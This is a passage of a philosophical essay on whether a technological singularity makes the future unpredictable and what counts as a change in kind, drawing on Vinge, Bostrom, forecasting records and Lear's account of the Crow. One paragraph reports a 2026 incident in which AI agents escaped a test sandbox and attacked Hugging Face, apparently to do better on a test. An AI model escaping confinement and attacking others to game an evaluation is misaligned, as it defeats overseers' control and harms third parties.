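The second premise is much more plausible for minds that differ from ours in quality than for minds that only think faster. Vinge called the faster minds "weakly superhuman". We have a fair idea of what they would do, because they would do what a person would do with more time. He called minds that differ in quality "strongly superhuman". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem.

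The conclusion has three versions. The weakest is that we cannot foresee the details, such as who will do what and when. A stronger version is that we cannot foresee the main features, such as whether there will still be people or whether one mind or many will be in charge. The strongest is that we cannot foresee anything. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, pointed out that we can predict an election without certainty, as long as we have reason to think some candidates more likely to win than others. The strongest version is therefore the claim that present knowledge gives us no reason to think any possible future more likely than any other.

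The argument can't support a conclusion stronger than its second premise. If we know only that we can't predict the details of a greater mind's behaviour, we can conclude only that we can't predict the details of the future.

Vinge's essay often seems to make the strongest version of the claim. It describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and says that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". But by September 1998 Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked the word. When Hanson later published his economic forecasts for the period after a singularity, Vinge praised their insights, adding only that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part, as Hanson reported. Vinge's work as a novelist may explain why he thought the future would be so hard to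 foresee. Novelists need particular characters with intelligible motives, and these become hard to imagine long before economists lose the ability to forecast wages and rents.

### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, and he gave three reasons for doubting it.

If the strongest version were true, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could not tell how any present action would affect the world after it. This shows that hardly anyone believes the strongest version, though it could still be true, since we may be that helpless. Vinge compared humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, who can set the initial conditions but may not know which nudge is the right one. On the strongest version, there would be no point in wondering which nudge was right. In his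 replies to the commentators, he said that if the takeoff was gradual, speculating about superhuman minds was a matter of life and death.

Bostrom's second objection was that physics and economics would still constrain the new minds. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Nielsen added that no mind could, for instance, send signals faster than light or build a device that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists proved the second limit only in 1982, using facts known since the 1920s, so people can still discover limits on far more advanced technology without knowing what it will be.

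Such limits are secure, but they mostly rule out outcomes. Bostrom's expanding sphere is a much more informative prediction but a much less secure one, because it assumes that the superintelligence wants something that more matter and energy would help it get. Vinge suspected that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with.

The third objection is that someone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict the eventual outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. People will create the superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. With advanced technology, it could then make the world conform to those values. Bostrom concluded that the future has a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each track leads to the state of the world that contains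 as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values.

Bostrom noted two limits to this method. We might know that a mind wanted as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in it would be like. The prediction also fails if the creators make a serious mistake and the machine ends up with values they did not intend. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that developers are "not clearly on track" to align AI with human interests, according to the newsletter *Telling the Future*. A forecaster using Bostrom's method therefore has to know what the creators want and whether they will succeed in building it into the machine.

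### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The second premise is partly true, as chess shows. Suppose a club player faces the world champion. If she could predict every move the champion would make, she could make those moves herself and play as well as the champion. So she can't predict them all, but she can predict with great confidence that she will lose.

A spectator who barely follows chess can even estimate how large a program's advantage over humans is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when a computer first beat the human champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put humans back in front. Chess programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Using this figure, the spectator can bet on a program that starts two pawns down, but would be wise to bet on the human if the program starts without its queen.

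These predictions depend on knowing the rules, the program's strength and its aim. If someone had secretly altered the program to lose as fast as possible, the spectator would lose the bet, and the program's skill would make that loss more certain. We only partly know the rules a superintelligence would play by, and its aim might be anything. The chess example refutes the claim that we can predict nothing about a stronger mind, but it doesn't show that we can predict the main features of a world that such minds control. To predict those, we would need to know what the minds want, as in Bostrom's third objection.

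Vinge and others had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds with goldfish or insects trying to understand people. In a discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney replied that insects cope rather well with people. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large moving animals, including people with nets. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside us for thousands of years with very crude models of what we do. Finney inferred that we might predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter to us, though we would never understand the thinking behind it.

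The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because a cockroach's instincts work for crumbs, footsteps and sudden light but not for the day the owner of the house calls a fumigator. That event matters most to the cockroach, and it depends on the owner's reasons.

### A horizon that moves

In More's version, the horizon moves to later dates as we advance, even though we can see fewer years ahead as progress accelerates. A simple model shows how both can be true.

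Suppose that we can see ahead only until technology has doubled. If growth is exponential and technology doubles every ten years, we can always see ten years ahead, and the horizon retreats by a year every year. Under hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity at date T, the next doubling always takes half the time that remains. In year t, we can therefore see (T − t)/2 years ahead, and the horizon lies at

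t + (T − t)/2 = (T + t)/2.

If T is 2100, people in 2000 can predict 50 years ahead, to 2050. People in 2050 can predict only 25 years ahead, to 2075, and people in 2090 only five, to 2095. The horizon gets closer but keeps moving later, as More described, and people reach it only at T. For the horizon to stay at a fixed date, the distance to it has to shrink by exactly one year every year. That would happen if nothing could be predicted beyond an event due on a known date, such as the arrival of superhuman minds.

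More and Kurzweil asked whether the singularity is a wall, and Kurzweil answered that people will enhance themselves with technology and so become better at understanding change. In his view, changes that nobody could follow today may make sense when they occur, and at any time they will be comprehensible to "someone", though perhaps only to a superintelligence at the leading edge. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the changes can be predicted, since people often understand an event once it has happened even though nobody predicted it. The reply also offers little reassurance to anyone who isn't at the leading edge, since someone else might understand the changes when she can't.

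The future could become unpredictable without infinite change, which Kurzweil thought was necessary, because events can be unpredictable for other reasons. For example, nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, although the draw will change very little about the world.

A horizon that always moves ahead of the observer is not an event, because people can never look back and agree on the date they crossed it. Vinge's version does have a date, but it is the date when superhuman minds arrive, and the horizon is only how that arrival looks beforehand.

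People at the same date also differ in how far ahead they can predict. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites this result and reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. AI is therefore helping people to predict the future, although it is also supposed to make the future unpredictable.

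It is uncertain how much further ahead AI could predict. Astral Codex Ten roughly estimated how well the best possible AI would forecast an event that will happen but that a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance. On average, the AI would give it between 54% and 62%, which is a useful gain but still leaves the outcome far from certain.

### The event horizon of a black hole

Kurzweil compared the wall to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from inside which not even light can escape. The comparison is useful mainly because a traveller may cross an event horizon without feeling it. What hurts a falling body is the difference in gravity between its two ends. For a body of length L at a distance r from a mass M, this difference is about 2GML/r³, where G is the gravitational constant. The event horizon is at r = 2GM/c², where c is the speed of light, so the difference there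 is

c⁶L/(4G²M²).

The tidal force at a black hole's horizon shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass. A black hole a few times as heavy as the Sun would tear a person apart before she reached the horizon. She would feel nothing unusual at the horizon of one as heavy as several million Suns, although she could never return.

If a technological singularity were like this, people could pass the point of no return without noticing, so life feeling normal would be no evidence that the point still lies ahead. *Telling the Future* draws a different lesson from the same physics. It is concerned less with the singularity than with the forces that could tear us apart on the way there.

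The analogy fails in other respects. An event horizon is in the same place for everyone outside the black hole, while a prediction horizon depends on the forecaster's skill. No information from inside a black hole reaches anyone outside, but people can learn what 2040 is like by waiting. Most importantly, an event horizon limits observation but not prediction. Physicists can use general relativity to calculate what happens to a traveller just inside it, and the equations fail only at the singularity in the centre. Vinge's stronger claim, that our models must be discarded, therefore corresponds to the singularity and not to its horizon, which makes "singularity" the better word for it.

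### Are forecasts getting worse?

If a horizon is approaching, forecasts made a fixed time ahead should become less accurate. If forecasters answer questions of similar difficulty each year about the following twelve months, their accuracy should fall towards that of someone who knows only how often such events usually happen. Once it reaches that level, the horizon is less than a year away. One bad year or one large miss would be weak evidence that a horizon is approaching.

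No one has run this test properly, but the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, comes close. Since 2018 it has published between six and ten predictions a year for the next twelve months and graded them afterwards. With half credit for partial successes, it scored 58% on its predictions from 2018 to 2021 and 56% on those from 2022 to 2025. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were clear hits, but five more were partly right. The scores show no clear decline, but the sample is small, the report grades its own predictions, and their boldness may have varied from year to year. The report says its misses have been mainly errors of timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export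 controls.

A larger survey asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The table gives some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
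| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters expected large changes, and most of them happened. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened, and the median forecast for a year later was off by less than one percentage point. The largest errors were in forecasts about money and public opinion, in opposite directions.

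Longer forecasts fared worse. In 2022, a tournament asked superforecasters and specialists when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and AI specialists 8.6%. That error does not by itself show that superhuman intelligence limits prediction, because forecasts about climate technology were also far off. The same superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat a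 simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule benefited from slow-moving questions, but it should have been among the first methods to fail if forecasters had reached a true limit on prediction.

The evidence from 2026 is similar. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters had expected progress to be much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow, while the heads of AI companies had expected it to be slightly too fast. Someone who expected the executives' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 identified the right causes of progress, but its numbers were too low. Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle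 of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

All of these were surprises about how fast AI would progress. The Olympiad question asked in what year a machine would win gold, so everyone who answered already had the idea of that event, and most of them predicted it too late. Similarly, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of experts and superforecasters, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Telling the Future* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026. The date may have astonished some respondents, but they would all have understood what had happened.

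A surprise in kind would be an important event that nobody could have written a forecasting question about, because the necessary concepts did not exist. In the strangest AI incident of 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on a test. Few would have guessed a detail like the motive, but the incident was not a surprise in kind, because Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement would fail.

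Forecasting contests are badly suited to finding surprises of this sort because they contain only questions that someone thought to ask. Their results are also a poor guide to skill at conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another and matter most for deciding where to nudge Vinge's avalanche. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

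### Whose ignorance?

A prediction horizon can exist at any pace of change. If minds we could not understand gradually took over the world's affairs, people at the start could know as little about the outcome as if the takeover had taken a week. But forecasters might predict a very fast rise in the output of familiar goods quite well.

A prediction horizon doesn't require any particular outcome. If a forecaster had better data or a better mind, her horizon would move even though the future stayed the same. "Singularity" in this sense describes the observer's ignorance, so it fits neither the timing view nor the substance view.

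Unpredictability is a poor definition of a singularity as a historical event, though it may still be a symptom of one. The weakest version, that we can't foresee the details, was as true in 1826 as it is in 2026, so it doesn't distinguish a singularity from ordinary history. The strongest version, that we can foresee nothing, is false if physics still holds afterward. The middle version, that we can't foresee the main features, may well be true today, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. But if its makers could reliably determine that and told the rest of us, much of the unpredictability would disappear even though the superintelligence would still arrive.

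## What makes a change one of kind rather than of degree

Defenders of the substance view must explain how life would have to differ after a singularity. They usually say the difference would be one of kind, or qualitative, meaning roughly that nobody could describe it as more or less of what was there before. Vinge relied on this idea when he distinguished minds that differ from ours in quality from minds that only run faster. But people use at least five criteria to decide whether a change is one of kind, and these often give different answers for the same change.

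### Thresholds

On the threshold criterion, a change is one of kind if a small increase in some quantity produces behaviour that was absent before. Heating water from 20°C to 99°C only makes it hotter. At sea level, water that reaches 100°C stops getting hotter and turns into steam, which takes up about 1,700 times as much space and can drive an engine.

This threshold is a temperature, and the change may still take a long time. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 540 times as much energy as heating it by one degree. A two-kilowatt kettle would do it in 19 minutes, while a 20-watt heater in a perfectly insulated pot would take 31 hours to produce the same steam.

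In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity even though everything obeys the same basic laws. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Nobody had seen the much heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Adding weight and atoms therefore gives sugar a lasting orientation that ammonia lacks, but flipping doesn't stop at an exact point in the series. Anderson explained that such transitions are perfectly sharp only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles, though something as large as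 a kettle of water comes very close.

Thresholds in society are harder to identify. Scientific American's *How a Landmark Physics Paper from the 1970s Uncannily Describes the COVID-19 Pandemic* applied Anderson's idea to weeks in which cases doubled every three days. Someone who worried on Monday about a late delivery of electronics was worrying by Friday about children whose school had sent them home. These are different problems, both caused by the rise in cases. But officials chose when to close the schools and later reopened them, whereas water boils at 100°C regardless of what anyone decides. Anderson suspected that physics had little to teach about cultural change, except that taking a complex system apart is much easier than working out from its parts how the whole will behave.

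### New wholes

Under the organisation criterion, a change is one of kind if individuals become parts of a larger unit. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called this a *metasystem transition*. As Sandberg describes it, separate systems come under a new level of control, which at first mainly coordinates them. The parts then specialise and the control becomes more effective.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry found this pattern several times in the history of life, for instance in the origin of many-celled organisms. Their test is whether things that could once reproduce on their own can now do so only as part of the whole. A liver cell meets this test. Its distant ancestors lived alone, but it dies with the body, and only eggs or sperm can carry the body's genes into another generation.

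A modern economy is a hard case because its members depend on one another much as cells do, but still control their own reproduction. Few city dwellers could feed themselves for a month without farmers, drivers and engineers whom they never meet, and most do a job that would be useless on its own. But they can have children without asking permission, and they can resign and move elsewhere. Sandberg adds that the transition is undefined until someone supplies a detailed model of the parts, so calling humanity a "superorganism" doesn't settle whether it has become one.

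### Capacities beyond the human range

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, offers a criterion for individuals. A *posthuman capacity* is a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human being could attain without new technology. He names three such capacities, though he doesn't claim that the list is complete:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive
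- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention, but also the ability to appreciate things like music and humour
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people

A being needs only one posthuman capacity to be posthuman. A man who stayed fit for three hundred years but was otherwise ordinary would therefore qualify. His life might still be wretched, as Bostrom allows that some posthuman lives would be.

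Bostrom imagines a gradual change. At first a person's bad knee heals, she follows difficult arguments more easily, and she gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. Bostrom points out that she is still within the human range and able to enjoy ordinary human company. Much later, when she has just turned 170, she and her friends speak a language that grew out of English over the previous century, and they use it to share thoughts that nobody without their enhancements could have.

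The 170-year-old is a clear case, mainly because of her new language. On its own, "greatly exceeds" means only that someone has a lot more of what people already have. The language lets her do something, and a person with slightly less ability couldn't do a slightly worse version of it. Someone who is healthy at 130 but thinks just as people do now is a harder case, because Bostrom doesn't say how much counts as "greatly". It is also unclear whether the definition covers a person who does all her hardest thinking with a machine and is quite ordinary without it, since it doesn't specify whether that capacity counts as hers.

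### Experiences that nobody can know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul considers change from the point of view of the person going through it. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if nobody can know what it is like before having it, and *personally* transformative if it alters a person's core preferences, values or goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with durian, a fruit whose smell people compare to dead rats. A person tasting it for the first time learns something no description could have taught her, but she remains much the same person. A *transformative experience* in the full sense is both epistemically and personally transformative.

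In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would gain immortality, great strength and new senses, but you would have to drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends have already become vampires. They say it is fabulous, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence, since they may enjoy being vampires only because they now have vampires' tastes. In an ordinary decision, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Here you don't know the value of being a vampire, and your current preferences may rate it differently from the preferences you would have afterwards.

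*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a predictive model can rank possible paths but can't determine what it will mean to become the person who lives one of them. So even if forecasters could describe a posthuman world in detail, people might be unable to tell whether they would want to live in it.

Gaining a new sense is the clearest case, while Paul's main example, parenthood, is more open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what it is like to be a parent. Paul replied that such a person may already have gone through the transformation. The reply is consistent, but it makes Paul's claim hard to test, because anyone who knows in advance what parenthood is like can be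 said to have already been transformed.

If parenthood qualifies, the criterion is too weak to define a singularity by itself, because billions of people have become parents and human affairs have continued. Prospective parents can also ask other parents what it is like, while the first posthumans would have nobody to ask. Bostrom suggests in *Transhumanist Values* that we may be no better able to imagine posthuman concerns and relationships than chimpanzees are to understand human philosophies and ambitions.

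### The Crow after the buffalo

On the concepts criterion, a change is one of kind if the ideas people used to judge their lives no longer apply to anything. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes such a change among the Crow, a people of the western United States who lived by hunting buffalo. Near the end of the nineteenth century, they gave up hunting under pressure and moved to a reservation. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, recalled that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

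Lear takes the remark more literally than most readers would. They would take it as an expression of grief, since plenty did happen. The Crow became farmers, and Plenty Coups led delegations to Washington. In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor explains that Lear's argument depends on what it meant to "count coups". A Crow warrior facing the enemy would plant a stick in the ground and then hold that line or die. Because the Crow moved with the herds, their borders moved too, and they needed rivals to recognise those borders. Planting the stick forced that recognition, so it brought the highest honour.

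Once wars between tribes had ended, a warrior could no longer count coups or even try to. He could still push a stick into the ground, but this would be only what Lear calls "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia". Lear compares two customers. One orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead, but she has still placed an order. The other lives in a future without restaurants, where nobody knows what ordering is, so she can't even try. The warrior was in the second customer's position. On Lear's reading, "nothing happened" means nothing took place that could count as an event in the story of a Crow life.

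This affected everyone because so much of Crow life revolved around war. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before the review and found that girls took their names from a famous man's exploits and that war was the main subject of prayer. A former warrior might still have children, but he could not pass on the skills a father was supposed to teach. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Taylor contrasts this with a violinist in a modern city who wakes up to find that concerts no longer exist. She has lost what mattered most to her, but she can still be a good wife or an active member of her church, because success in those roles never depended on the violin.

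Defeat and suffering aren't enough to meet the criterion. *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* gives the examples of Athens, which lost a war of nearly thirty years and for a time its democracy, and the American South after the Civil War. Both were devastated, but neither lost all the terms in which its people understood their lives. The Southern example reflects the perspective of those who lost the war; for the four million people freed from slavery, the change was much deeper. Mining villages in Wales and West Virginia that lost their mines are harder to classify. Taylor calls what happened to them a less drastic version of the same loss of terms. A former miner still has his chapel and his family, but may have lost the work by which his neighbours judged a man.

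There is reason to doubt Lear's reading of the remark. Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream* quotes more of it, including Plenty Coups's next words, that there was little singing anywhere and that his listener knew that part of his life as well as he did. He may have ended his story there simply because the listener had seen the rest. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what Plenty Coups believed about Crow concepts. But the main argument rests instead on what counting coups was and on the end of the wars that gave it a point.

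### When technology unsettles concepts

Philosophers of technology study a milder process called *conceptual disruption*. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues define it in *Introduction* as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may lead people to revise the concept. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, mechanical ventilators kept patients' hearts beating when their brains showed no activity. Doctors didn't know whether to call these patients dead, and a medical committee eventually proposed the new concept of brain death.

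Van de Poel and colleagues would call a case like this a conceptual *gap* if no existing concept fits it, an *overlap* if conflicting concepts both fit, and a *misalignment* if a concept no longer fits our values. A genetically modified tomato is an example of overlap because it seems both natural and artificial. Responsibility could be an example of misalignment. If it requires control, nobody may be responsible when an autonomous drone attacks the wrong target, although most people think somebody should be.

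In these examples, people have a new thing and don't know which concept to apply to it, whereas the Crow had a concept and nothing left to apply it to. The examples also differ in how much of life they affect. Brain death matters greatly to some families and to transplant surgeons, but it did not change most people's idea of a good life. Conceptual disruption therefore meets the concepts criterion only if it affects the ideas people use to judge how well they are living.

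Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, lists depth and pace as two of seven features that make a technology more disruptive. Depth is the extent to which a technology affects deeply held beliefs, values, norms and basic human capacities. The floppy disk upended an industry, but its effect was shallow because it didn't change the nature of work or any fundamental concept. Pace adds to disruption because, for Hopster, a disruption is typically sudden and disorderly. A *transformation*, as he uses the term, can be slow, as long as it changes the foundations of a society and is hard to undo. So a deep change that took three centuries instead of thirty years would be just as deep, though less disruptive.

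More recent work concentrates on how disruption affects people while it is happening. Joel Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, argue that disruption makes it harder for people to know which norms to follow and to coordinate with one another. They regard this as a burden even when the eventual result is moral progress. The confusion may end even if the change that caused it lasts.

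### Writing, the pill and the move to the city

The table shows how much the criteria differ when applied to three familiar changes. The results are rough, and some depend on whose life is considered.

| Criterion | Writing | The contraceptive pill | Moving from farm to city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Doubtful: lists and accounts grew into full sentences over centuries | Doubtful: reliability is a matter of degree | No: nothing new happens when half a country is urban |
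| Organisation | Partly: it helped large states to form | No | Partly: people depend on strangers, but can leave |
| Capacity | Yes, if written records count as memory | No, on Bostrom's list | No |
| Experience | Partly: few readers remember learning to read | Not in itself, but it makes parenthood a choice | Yes for many migrants, no for their grandchildren |
| Concepts | Mostly no: it added more than it removed | Yes, for sex and marriage | Yes, if the village disappears too |

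The case for writing as a change of kind is strongest on capacity. Bostrom's definition has to be adjusted, since it compares people with current humans, who can already write. Compared with people who had only their own memories, a clerk with an archive could look up an enormous amount. Hopster also says that writing changed how we think, which would mean it did more than store information. But people kept most of their earlier standards and could, for example, still admire a neighbour for being brave or generous.

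The contraceptive pill shows how a change of degree can make a practical difference in kind without a sharp threshold. If a contraceptive method has a 15% chance of failing each year, a woman who relies on it for ten years has about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of avoiding pregnancy. Her chance rises to about 60% if the annual failure rate is 5%, and to about 90% if it is 1%. When her chance is only 20%, she can hope to finish a medical degree before having children, but at 90% she can plan on it.

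Van de Poel and colleagues report that the proportion of women studying law and medicine rose dramatically soon after the pill became available to unmarried women. People also began to marry later, including those who didn't use the pill. Other social changes contributed. Still, sex, marriage and having children had formed a single package by which people judged one another, and the three became separate. None of this counts under the capacity criterion, because control over fertility isn't one of Bostrom's three capacities.

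Whether the move from farm to city is a change in kind depends on whether anyone still lives by the standards the migrant left with. If her village still exists, she can send money home, buy land there and return as a success in her neighbours' eyes. Her old standards still apply, even if she now lives far from the people who share them. If everyone leaves, nobody remains to admire a well-kept field, and her position is a little closer to that of the Crow, even though her own journey is the same.

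So two people can agree on every fact about the pill and still disagree about whether it brought a change in kind, because one is considering what people can do and the other how they judge one another. The same can happen with a singularity. The concepts criterion is closest to Ulam's remark that human affairs, as we know them, could not continue. More's posthuman condition mostly concerns capacity, and could in principle arrive in a society that still admired the same things.

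### "They have more money"

Anderson ended his paper with an exchange between two novelists in Paris. Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us, and Hemingway replies, "Yes, they have more money." Someone could answer any claim about a difference in kind the same way, by saying that steam is water with more energy, or that a posthuman would be a person with more memory and more years.

Taken literally, the objection is right, because we can always find some quantity that has gone up. But by that standard, hardly any change would be one of kind. It is more useful to ask whether describing a change as more or less of something leaves out what matters. If someone who had only ever seen water between 20°C and 90°C were told that it would get hotter, she would expect hotter water. What she was told would be true, but it wouldn't lead her to expect steam. Similarly, physicists had all the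 basic laws they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some very cold materials lose all electrical resistance, for thirty years before anyone explained it. Superconductivity would be new even if they had understood it immediately, since the resistance vanishes whether or not anyone knows why. But the delay shows how little we may learn about a system's behavior from being told that it has more particles and follows the same laws.

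According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Amy Kind makes a similar objection to Paul. She thinks that transformative experiences are only harder to imagine than others, and that someone with a good imagination could use the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. This is plausible for parenthood but much less so for a new sense, because a deaf person has no fainter version of hearing to start from.

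The objection is most damaging to the idea that a longer life is enough for a change in kind. A healthy life of 170 years is about twice as long as many people get now, and nothing about that number suggests a threshold. Anyone who thinks such a life would be different in kind has to identify something else that comes with the extra years.

### Change without a boundary

Another objection comes from the ancient paradox of the heap:

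1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. If some number of grains is not a heap, adding one more grain does not make it a heap.
3. Therefore a million grains are not a heap.

When the sorites argument about grains and heaps is applied to small improvements to a human being, it seems to prove that nobody could ever become posthuman. According to this objection, a change that is gradual enough never crosses a boundary and so is never a change in kind.

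But the argument must be faulty, since a million grains can obviously make a heap. One diagnosis is that its second premise is only almost true. Suppose each extra grain makes the statement "this is not a heap" 0.1 percentage points less true. Nobody would notice a single step, but after a thousand steps the statement has gone from completely true to completely false. Philosophers disagree about whether truth really comes in degrees, but few conclude that there are no heaps, or that children never become adults because no single day makes the difference.

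The paradox does show that a change in kind may have no date. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of love. Smiling at a stranger isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee or dinner with her. Yet decades later, the person who smiled finds that he has become someone he could not have imagined. There is also no obvious dividing line between those of Anderson's molecules that flip constantly and those that never flip. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what day a singularity occurred, but it doesn't count against the claim that the world before and after differ in kind.

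The experience criterion needs more care when change is gradual. At every stage of Bostrom's story, the person may be able to imagine the next stage quite well, even though she could never have imagined the last stage from the first. She could go through the whole change without any experience that was transformative when it came. The criterion has to compare the beginning with the end, because checking each step separately would miss the change.

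### Getting used to it

The third objection is that people adapt, as the Crow did, so no change feels like one of kind for long. At nine, Plenty Coups went alone into the woods for a ritual and dreamt of a storm that felled every tree but one. A chickadee sat in that tree. The Crow associated the bird with listening and learning from others, and they took the dream to mean that their way of life would end but that they could survive if they learned as the chickadee did. Plenty Coups later led them into farming, encouraged the young to go to university and helped them keep control of large territories by lobbying in Washington. Lear calls his attitude *radical hope*, which is hope for something good that one doesn't yet have the concepts to understand.

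This is evidence that the Crow created new standards, which they would not have needed to do if the old ones had still applied. Even the meaning of courage had to change, from holding a line in battle to facing an uncertain future without illusions. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear doesn't say which chief was right, but Taylor thinks Plenty Coups had the better grasp of reality. The two chiefs disagreed partly about what honour now required, and a merely quantitative change probably would not have made that so hard to settle.

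How a change feels is also a poor measure of its depth. People born after a change have nothing to get used to, which is why writing doesn't amaze literate adults. For those who live through it, the feeling depends on pace as well as depth, since they are more likely to feel a rupture if the change takes a few years than if it takes several generations.

Not everyone adapts equally well, either. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026) argues that adaptation takes abilities and resources that some people lack, so disruption tends to sustain existing inequalities. Taylor describes the despair, alcohol abuse and domestic violence that have followed the destruction of many indigenous cultures. The Crow adapted as a nation, but saying that "people adapt" leaves out those who never recovered.

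The objection makes an important point about modern societies, which Taylor thinks have taught people to be proud of reinventing themselves by changing jobs and skills whenever the economy requires it. A society that admires flexibility above all could go through enormous changes in capacity or organisation and still judge lives much as it did before. By the concepts criterion, the same technology might then bring a change in kind to one community and not to another. We should expect such differences if the criterion concerns how people judge their lives, though they may be inconvenient for someone who wants a single verdict for all humanity.

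### Questions for each candidate

The same questions apply to longer life, greater minds, a different society and different purposes, and a yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others.

- Which quantity increases, and does anything appear at high values that was absent at low ones?
- Do people who used to live as separate individuals become parts of something larger, and could they still leave it?
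- Which capacity goes far beyond the present human maximum, and what can its owner do that nobody can do now?
- Could anyone know beforehand what the new life is like, and would she still want the same things once she had it?
- Which of the ideas by which people now judge their lives would have nothing left to apply to?
- Whom does the change reach, and could they go back?

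## Living without ageing or without end

Some writers promise a life far longer than 170 years and call it immortality, a word that covers four different things.

- *Longer healthy life* means that people stay well for more years but still grow old and die.
- *Agelessness* means that a person's risk of dying no longer rises as she gets older, though she can still die.
- *Survival by copying* means that a person's mind continues in a computer after her body has gone.
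- *Deathlessness* means that nothing could kill her, even if she wanted to die.

The article *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the writer Bryan Appleyard on "medical immortality", a slightly stronger form of agelessness in which infections can't kill us either, though he wrote that "plainly we can still be killed."

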